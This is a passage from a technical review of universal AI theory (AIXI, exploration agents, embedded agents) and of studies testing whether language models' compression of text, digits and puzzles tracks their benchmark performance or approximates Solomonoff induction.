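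Other agents explore more. *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (2016) analyses an agent that picks an environment at random, with probability equal to its current weight, acts for a while as if that environment were the true one, and then picks again. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, it would try B about one time in five. The paper proves that this agent's expected performance approaches the optimum. If the agent can always recover from its mistakes, its average shortfall per cycle also shrinks towards zero.

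This solution has limits. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) notes that in general environments an agent can fall into traps it cannot escape, so no such bound on the shortfall is possible. Optimality in the long run also ignores the damage, because it compares the agent with the best it could still do. An agent stuck behind the wrong door therefore counts as optimal. Leike and Hutter add that one exploring agent, BayesExp, must take actions that it predicts are very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous.

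No agent can avoid the problem entirely. Lattimore and Hutter describe an environment in which "up" always gives a reward of ½ and "down" gives nothing. An agent that learns to act optimally there must eventually stop making long runs of "down" choices. But in another environment that has looked the same up to that point, a long enough run of "down" unlocks a reward of 1 forever, and this agent will never discover it.

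### What prediction leaves out

Better predictions can help an agent choose better actions. If its estimate of the expected total reward is off by at most 0.01 for every action, the action it chooses is at most 0.02 worse than the best one. But this requires accurate estimates even for actions the agent doesn't take, and AIXI is only guaranteed to learn about the actions it takes.

Low log loss doesn't guarantee much reward either. Legg describes an environment with N buttons, only one of which gives a reward, which is 1 every time the agent presses it. With about a million buttons (2²⁰), identifying the right one takes only 20 bits of information. An agent that starts with no idea which it is has to try them one by one, and presses about half a million wrong buttons on average. Yet it expects each new button to fail and is nearly always right, so its total log loss is exactly 20 bits, however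 long the search takes. The search is slow because each press rules out only one button, whereas a passive predictor sees the right answer after every guess.

An agent also needs a goal. Leike and Hutter describe AIXI's "twin sister", which predicts with the same prior as AIXI but chooses actions to minimise expected reward. It gets the lowest possible score on Υ.

An agent's success also depends on how far ahead it plans. Legg and Hutter describe a playground slide where resting at the bottom earns a small reward, climbing earns none, and sliding down earns 16 times as much as resting would in the same round. Rewards halve each round, but climbing and then sliding still earns more than five times as much as resting twice. An agent that considers only the current round's reward never climbs, even if it knows exactly what each action will do.

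An agent may also gain nothing by predicting most of what it sees. Legg and Hutter imagine a very complex environment that gives the maximum reward whatever the agent does, so every policy is optimal, including doing nothing. They acknowledge that an incorrect model can be good enough if the parts it gets wrong have no effect on reward.

Compression gives every bit equal weight. Suppose that after each action an agent receives a 1,000-bit camera image and one more bit showing which of two actions was rewarded. One model learns enough about the scenery to save 100 bits per image but can only guess the last bit, so it needs 901 bits to encode each cycle. Another learns nothing about the scenery but always predicts the last bit correctly, so it needs 1,000. The first model compresses better, but an agent using the second gets twice as much reward on average.

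Kim and Lee (2026), in *A Model-Free Universal AI*, describe an agent called AIQI that has no model of its environment and doesn't simulate the future. It uses universal induction to predict only how much reward will follow each action. It usually picks the action with the highest predicted reward, but sometimes picks at random to explore. Kim and Lee prove that its performance comes within any chosen margin of the optimum in the long run if the correct predictor of its own rewards is among its hypotheses. This supports the view that prediction is central to intelligence, since AIQI does little besides predict. But it doesn't need to predict its observations, which are what a compressor has to encode.

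Defenders of the compression view can answer that an agent facing all possible environments cannot know in advance what will matter. Scenery that is irrelevant in one environment may show where the reward is in another, and Υ includes both environments. This is a good reason for an agent with unlimited resources to predict everything. But an agent with limited memory and time has to choose what to predict, and it can't determine from code length alone which bits affect its reward.

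### Versions a computer can run

AIXI is incomputable because its prior is. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2007) proposes a computable version, AIXItl, which considers only programs of at most l bits that take at most t steps per cycle. Each program outputs an action and an estimate of the reward that will follow. AIXItl takes the action with the highest estimate, considering only programs that it can prove never overestimate the reward. Hutter shows that AIXItl is at least as good as any other agent within the same limits, by a version of the intelligence ordering that relies on such proofs. But its computing time per cycle is on the order of t × 2^l, which for l = 100 is about 10³⁰ times as long as running one program.

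In 2011, Joel Veness and colleagues published a more practical version that combined a prediction method from data compression with a search that samples possible futures instead of checking them all. Hutter reported in 2012 that this single program learned noughts and crosses, a simple form of poker, and Pac-Man by trial and error, without being told the rules. It is an early example of a compression method guiding an agent's actions, although the search and the reward signal were separate from the compression method.

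### An agent outside its world

*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), whose co-authors include Hutter, Legg and Cole Wyeth, treats universal AI as the theoretical endpoint of machine intelligence and describes it as well understood. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) says that researchers consider AIXI a "theoretical gold standard" for a single agent, but notes that a bad prior can keep it from ever acting optimally.

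The theory applies less clearly to a machine that is part of the world it acts in. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) compares AIXI to a person playing a video game, who sees the screen and presses buttons but isn't inside the game. AIXI's definition assumes that nothing in the environment can overwrite its way of choosing actions. A real computer obeys the same physics as everything around it, so events in the world can damage or change it.

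The most direct remedy is to let the universal prior predict the agent's actions and observations as one sequence. Wyeth and Hutter test this idea on a simple environment where the reward always equals the agent's last action, 0 or 1. They prove that for some sequences of actions, the predictor never reliably learns this rule. But if its probabilities are rescaled to add up to 1, the predictor learns every deterministic environment, whatever the agent does. The failures occur on specially chosen sequences that the agent might never produce, so Wyeth and Hutter leave open whether such an agent would behave well in reasonable environments.

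Wyeth and Hutter are more optimistic about an approach that uses a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions about programs that can themselves consult it. The oracle lets an agent include itself among the things it predicts. Kim and Lee use the same device to show that AIQI's main assumption can hold. A known procedure approximates the oracle's answers ever more closely, so the approach could lead to practical approximations of AIXI. But the theory still assumes unlimited computing power, and Wyeth and Hutter say it is unclear how such an agent would treat improvements to itself.

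## Do language models bear the theory out?

Nobody can run Solomonoff induction or AIXI, but researchers can measure how well a language model compresses text and compare that with how well it does other tasks. Developers first train a language model to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) and score its predictions by log loss. This stage, called pre-training, therefore rewards the same predictions that an arithmetic coder needs to compress text well.

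### Counting the weights

The Hutter Prize and MDL count the size of the model as well as the data, but a language model's log loss leaves out its weights, the numbers it learns in training. In *Language Modeling Is Compression*, Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2023) measured compression with and without the weights. They cut enwik9 into pieces of 2,048 bytes and compressed each piece using a model's predictions and an arithmetic coder. Llama 2, a Meta model with 7 billion weights, reduced the file to 8.9% of its original size. LZMA2, an ordinary compression program, reduced it to 23.0%, even though it could use the whole file as context. But at two bytes each, Llama 2's weights take up 14 GB, and including them raises its total to 1,408.9%.

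When the compressed size included the model's weights, a model with 3.2 million weights did best, at 17.7% of the original size. It had trained on the first tenth of the same file. Llama 2's weights take up 14 GB. It compresses a file further than LZMA2 does by about 14% of the original size, so it would need to compress about 100 GB of similar text to make up for its weights.

Gwern Branwen's essay *Towards a Better Hutter Prize* (2026) applies the same reasoning to today's larger models. A model that is 1 TB larger than its rival and saves 0.01 bits per byte breaks even only after compressing about 800 TB of text. Branwen considers the prize's rule sound in theory but says it excludes the huge models and datasets that have driven recent progress. Branwen also thinks the contest has had almost no visible influence on mainstream AI in 20 years.

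Branwen proposes freezing each entry and then scoring it on later edits to Wikipedia. Entrants would also receive the current champion's predictions and score only by improving on them. Entries can't memorise text that doesn't exist yet, so the contest wouldn't need to count their size. But the score would no longer put an upper bound on the Kolmogorov complexity of anything, so the contest would test prediction rather than the search for short programs.

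Sequential coding also avoids counting the weights in the compressed size, because the decompressor relearns them as it decodes. Delétang and colleagues note that the total is then the log loss plus the size of the training script, but that this approach would take too much computation for their models. If a model averages 0.8 bits per byte during one pass over 10 TB of text, it compresses that text to 1 TB, however many weights it has.

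This reply works only for the text the model learned from. It doesn't justify the 8.9% figure for enwik9, because Llama 2 learned mostly from other text. A decompressor would need that text too, so the archive would have to include it.

### Do better compressors get higher scores?

In *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) compared 31 public base models (pre-trained but not trained further) on 12 benchmarks covering knowledge and common sense, coding, and mathematics. They measured each model's bits per character on about 100 million characters of web pages, code or mathematics papers, depending on the area. They chose recent text that the models were unlikely to have trained on, and gave every model the same 1,900-token context.

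The correlation between bits per character and average score was −0.93 overall and about −0.95 within each area, where −1 would mean that the points lay exactly on a falling straight line. A model's overall average score was typically about 3 percentage points away from the fitted line. The models came from many organisations and had different designs, so the pattern wasn't limited to one family.

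The correlation was much weaker when the text didn't match the skill, as when Huang and colleagues used how well models compressed web pages to predict mathematics scores, or code to predict knowledge scores. Alibaba's Qwen models scored higher in mathematics than their compression predicted. Huang and colleagues left them out of the mathematics fit because the models had probably seen some of the benchmark questions in training.

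Xuyang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Is Compression Really Linear with Code Intelligence?*, tried the coding comparison on newer models and found no clear correlation. They suspected that some models scored lower because their answers were badly formatted, while others had similar questions in their pre-training data. They therefore trained each model further on 4,995 examples of the answer format and tested it on more tasks and programming languages.

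A strong relationship then appeared, but it was logarithmic, with a correlation of −0.956 between bits per character and the logarithm of the score. Each equal saving in bits therefore multiplies the score by the same factor, so the gains get larger as compression improves, though this can't continue indefinitely because no score can exceed 100%. Xuyang and colleagues suggest that Huang's straight line was a short stretch of this curve. They report a typical error of 0.057 for the logarithmic fit and 0.115 for a straight line, but the first figure seems to be in units of the log score, so the two may not be comparable. The fit was worse for individual tasks, and poor for the database language SQL.

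These studies don't show that better compression causes higher scores, because more computing power or better data usually improves both. All the models also learned mainly by predicting the next token. Without a system that became capable in some other way, the studies can't establish whether intelligence requires compression.

*Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) gives more controlled evidence. It compares models of several sizes trained with different strategies for stretching limited data. Models with the same number of bits per byte on text held back from training performed about equally well on other tasks, regardless of size or strategy. But small models get almost no answers right on the harder benchmarks, so for those the paper measures how many bits a model needs to encode the correct answer, which means that part of the result compares one code length with another.

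### Training beyond prediction

Most people use models that were trained further, either on example answers or by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful outputs. Huang and colleagues excluded these models because they no longer predict arbitrary text well.

A model that compresses text better after pre-training can perform worse after further training. Developers usually make smaller adjustments to a model's weights towards the end of pre-training, which generally lowers its log loss and so improves its compression. *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that skipping this step can produce a model that performs better after training on example answers.

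*How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (2025) gives a clearer example, using a small model and an artificial task. The model had to say whether a string of bits contained an odd or even number of 1s. Some of its training examples worked through the string step by step, and the rest gave only the answer. When worked examples were rare, the model gave short answers and did no better than chance, even after almost 13 million examples. Reinforcement learning then raised its accuracy to 100% after a handful of sequences, presumably because the model had already learned the step-by-step method but rarely used it.

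This kind of improvement can make compression worse. Suppose that 10% of the training examples show their working, and that the model has learned this proportion exactly. Encoding whether an example shows its working then takes about 0.5 bits on average. If reinforcement learning makes the model show its working 99% of the time, encoding the same information takes about 6 bits on average. The model now predicts its original training data less well but does the task much better.

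For agents that use tools, *Agentic System as Compressor* (Qin and Zhang, 2026) proposes measuring the code length of the whole system. The sender and receiver share a model, tools and documents, and only the message between them counts toward the code length. If many answers would be acceptable, the sender can try numbered random seeds until the system produces one of them, then send that seed's number. If no seed works, the sender encodes a full answer with arithmetic coding. With 1,024 seeds, sending the number takes 10 bits, plus one bit to indicate which method the sender used.

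In five small experiments, on tasks including chess moves, protein sequences and question answering, adding tools or other components shortened the code. This measure doesn't have to count details that are irrelevant to the task, but someone must first decide which answers are acceptable. Qin and Zhang don't test whether agents with shorter codes complete more tasks. The two papers on further training also don't test whether Huang's correlation holds after that training, so the strongest evidence for the link between compression and intelligence still comes from base models.

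### Do language models approximate Solomonoff induction?

Language models can predict data other than text. Delétang and colleagues found that Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights trained mainly on text, compressed patches of photographs to 43.4% of their original size and recorded speech to 16.4%. PNG, a specialised image format, compressed the photographs to 58.5%, and FLAC, a specialised audio format, compressed the speech to 30.3%. Chinchilla's figures exclude the size of its weights. By contrast, small models trained only on Wikipedia roughly doubled the size of the photographs. Results like Chinchilla's could be read as evidence that large language models are practical versions of Solomonoff's universal predictor.

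Wan and Mei (2025) try to prove the claim in the title of their paper, *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction*. For any text x, they turn a language model into a family of programs. Each program contains the model's weights, a compressed copy of x, the number of steps needed to decode it, and a random seed. It decompresses x and then uses the seed to generate a continuation.

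The output of every such program begins with x, so each one contributes to the universal prior M(x). Wan and Mei call the sum of these contributions M̄(x). It can't exceed M(x), because M(x) also includes the contributions of other programs. Lower log loss makes the compressed copy shorter and M̄(x) larger, so they conclude that training brings M̄ closer to M. For long texts, the next-token probabilities implied by M̄ nearly match the language model's. Wan and Mei infer that the model's predictions approximate Solomonoff induction.

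One problem is that building the weights into the reference machine leaves out their length. For Llama 2, an interpreter for that machine would have to contain about 112 billion bits of weights. The invariance theorem permits this, but a regret bound with such a large constant is too loose to be useful for a file the size of enwik9. The same method would work for any computable predictor, however bad, which is close to Sterkenburg's objection to using M as a standard.

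The proof also doesn't show that M̄ gets close to M. A short program can print a million digits of π, so M might give them a probability of 2^−1,000. A language model that treats the digits as random needs about 3.3 bits for each, so M̄ gives them a probability below 2^−3,000,000. Better predictions of ordinary text would raise M̄ for that text but wouldn't close this gap. According to *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim, 2026), a later version of Wan and Mei's paper explicitly assumes that M̄ is already close to M.

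Zenil and colleagues accept the construction but argue that training on log loss doesn't by itself lead to Solomonoff induction. A sufficiently flexible model minimises its expected log loss by reproducing the probabilities of its training data, and this objective doesn't favour short programs. They acknowledge that a network could still learn to favour them, so they tested 26 versions of open models with 0.8 to 35 billion weights.

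The models had to predict sequences of the digits 0, 1 and 2. Zenil and colleagues listed 177,591 simple programs that generate such sequences, for example by repeating a block or by calculating each digit from the previous two. A mixture of these programs, weighted by length, served as a small, computable stand-in for M. They also used a simple alternative, the Krichevsky–Trofimov (KT) code, which predicts each digit from how often it has occurred so far, regardless of order.

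Under the regret bound, a mixture that gives KT a weight of 10% can never trail KT by more than log₂ 10, or 3.32 bits. All 26 models exceeded this limit within 24 digits on the sequence where they did worst. The best trailed KT by 4.5 bits, the median by 36.5 and the worst by 128. On that sequence, the worst model did far worse than assigning equal probability to the three digits throughout, which would give a total loss of only 38 bits.

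However, the 3.32-bit limit comes from giving KT a 10% weight, and Solomonoff's M may give it less. If the shortest program for KT takes 40 bits on the reference machine, M could trail KT by about 40 bits, more than the median model did. Zenil and colleagues note that a language model might satisfy a bound with a larger constant. The test therefore shows that the models lack the guarantee of one particular mixture, but it doesn't rule out that they approximate M in a looser sense.

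Longer sequences provide better evidence, because a predictor that includes KT in its mixture can't keep falling further behind it. Over 256 digits, the three models closest to the limit settled at about 7 to 13 bits behind KT, while three others kept falling further behind. Even this result is uncertain, because the test considers only the probabilities for 0, 1 and 2 and rescales them to add up to 1, and the three models that settled had put the most probability on other tokens. The models also had to predict each digit directly, without working through the problem or writing a program. Zenil and colleagues limit their conclusions to this task and this way of presenting the digits.

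Another of their experiments separates compression from finding the underlying rule. They gave several predictors the first 16 bits of each of 48 sequences and tested them on the next 64. Context-tree weighting, a data-compression method, had a much lower log loss on the next bit than a small neural network trained on the same 16 bits (0.81 against 6.89). But both got only about 54% of the later bits right. The network's loss was so high because it often gave the wrong bit a high probability, so context-tree weighting may have compressed better simply because its predictions were less confident.

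Predictors that searched a list of 11,250 possible rules did better, and it helped that the list included the right rule. Favouring shorter programs did not help in this test. An equally weighted mixture of the rules that fitted the first 16 bits got 75% of the later bits right, while a mixture that favoured shorter programs got 65%.

### A puzzle solver that only compresses

In *ARC-AGI Without Pretraining*, Liao and Gu (2025) built a system that learns only by compressing the puzzle it is solving. The puzzles come from ARC-AGI-1, a benchmark of reasoning from few examples. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids linked by a hidden rule, such as "move every object one cell to the right". The solver must apply the rule to a new grid.

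In principle, one could look for the shortest program that prints all the known grids and fills in the missing one with anything. Such a program would probably apply the hidden rule to the missing grid too, because treating that grid differently would take extra code. Searching all programs would take far too long, so Liao and Gu's system, CompressARC, trains a small neural network instead.

The network turns random numbers into probabilities for the colour of every cell. CompressARC totals the bits needed to specify suitable random numbers and the bits needed to correct the network's predictions for the known grids. It then adjusts the network and the distribution of the random numbers to reduce this total. The missing grid adds nothing to the total, and the network's prediction for that grid is the answer. CompressARC starts from scratch on each puzzle and takes about 20 minutes.

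CompressARC solved 20% of the public evaluation puzzles with two guesses per puzzle. A standard network trained only on each puzzle's own examples solved 0.75%. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of compression, because Liao and Gu also designed CompressARC's network by hand for this kind of puzzle. For example, it initially treats all colours and rotations alike, and it has built-in operations for shifting patterns across a grid. They used the benchmark's training puzzles to guide this design, although the system never trains on them.

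CompressARC's total also leaves out the network's 76,000 weights. At two bytes each, they would take 152 KB, while ten 30-by-30 grids in ten colours need less than 4 KB even without compression. CompressARC therefore does not literally find a short program for the puzzle.

Systems that learn from more data than CompressARC score higher. On the same public evaluation puzzles, Liao and Gu cite a score of 40.3% for the Hierarchical Reasoning Model, a neural network trained only on ARC-AGI puzzles, and 31% for a version trained on the test puzzles alone. OpenAI's o3, which was trained on internet-scale data, scored 87.5% in 2024 on a different set of ARC-AGI-1 puzzles. Pre-training also minimises code length, so o3's score isn't evidence against compression as a training method. CompressARC is still evidence that compressing a single puzzle can reveal some hidden rules, but it doesn't show that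 this approach can compete with learning from large amounts of other data.
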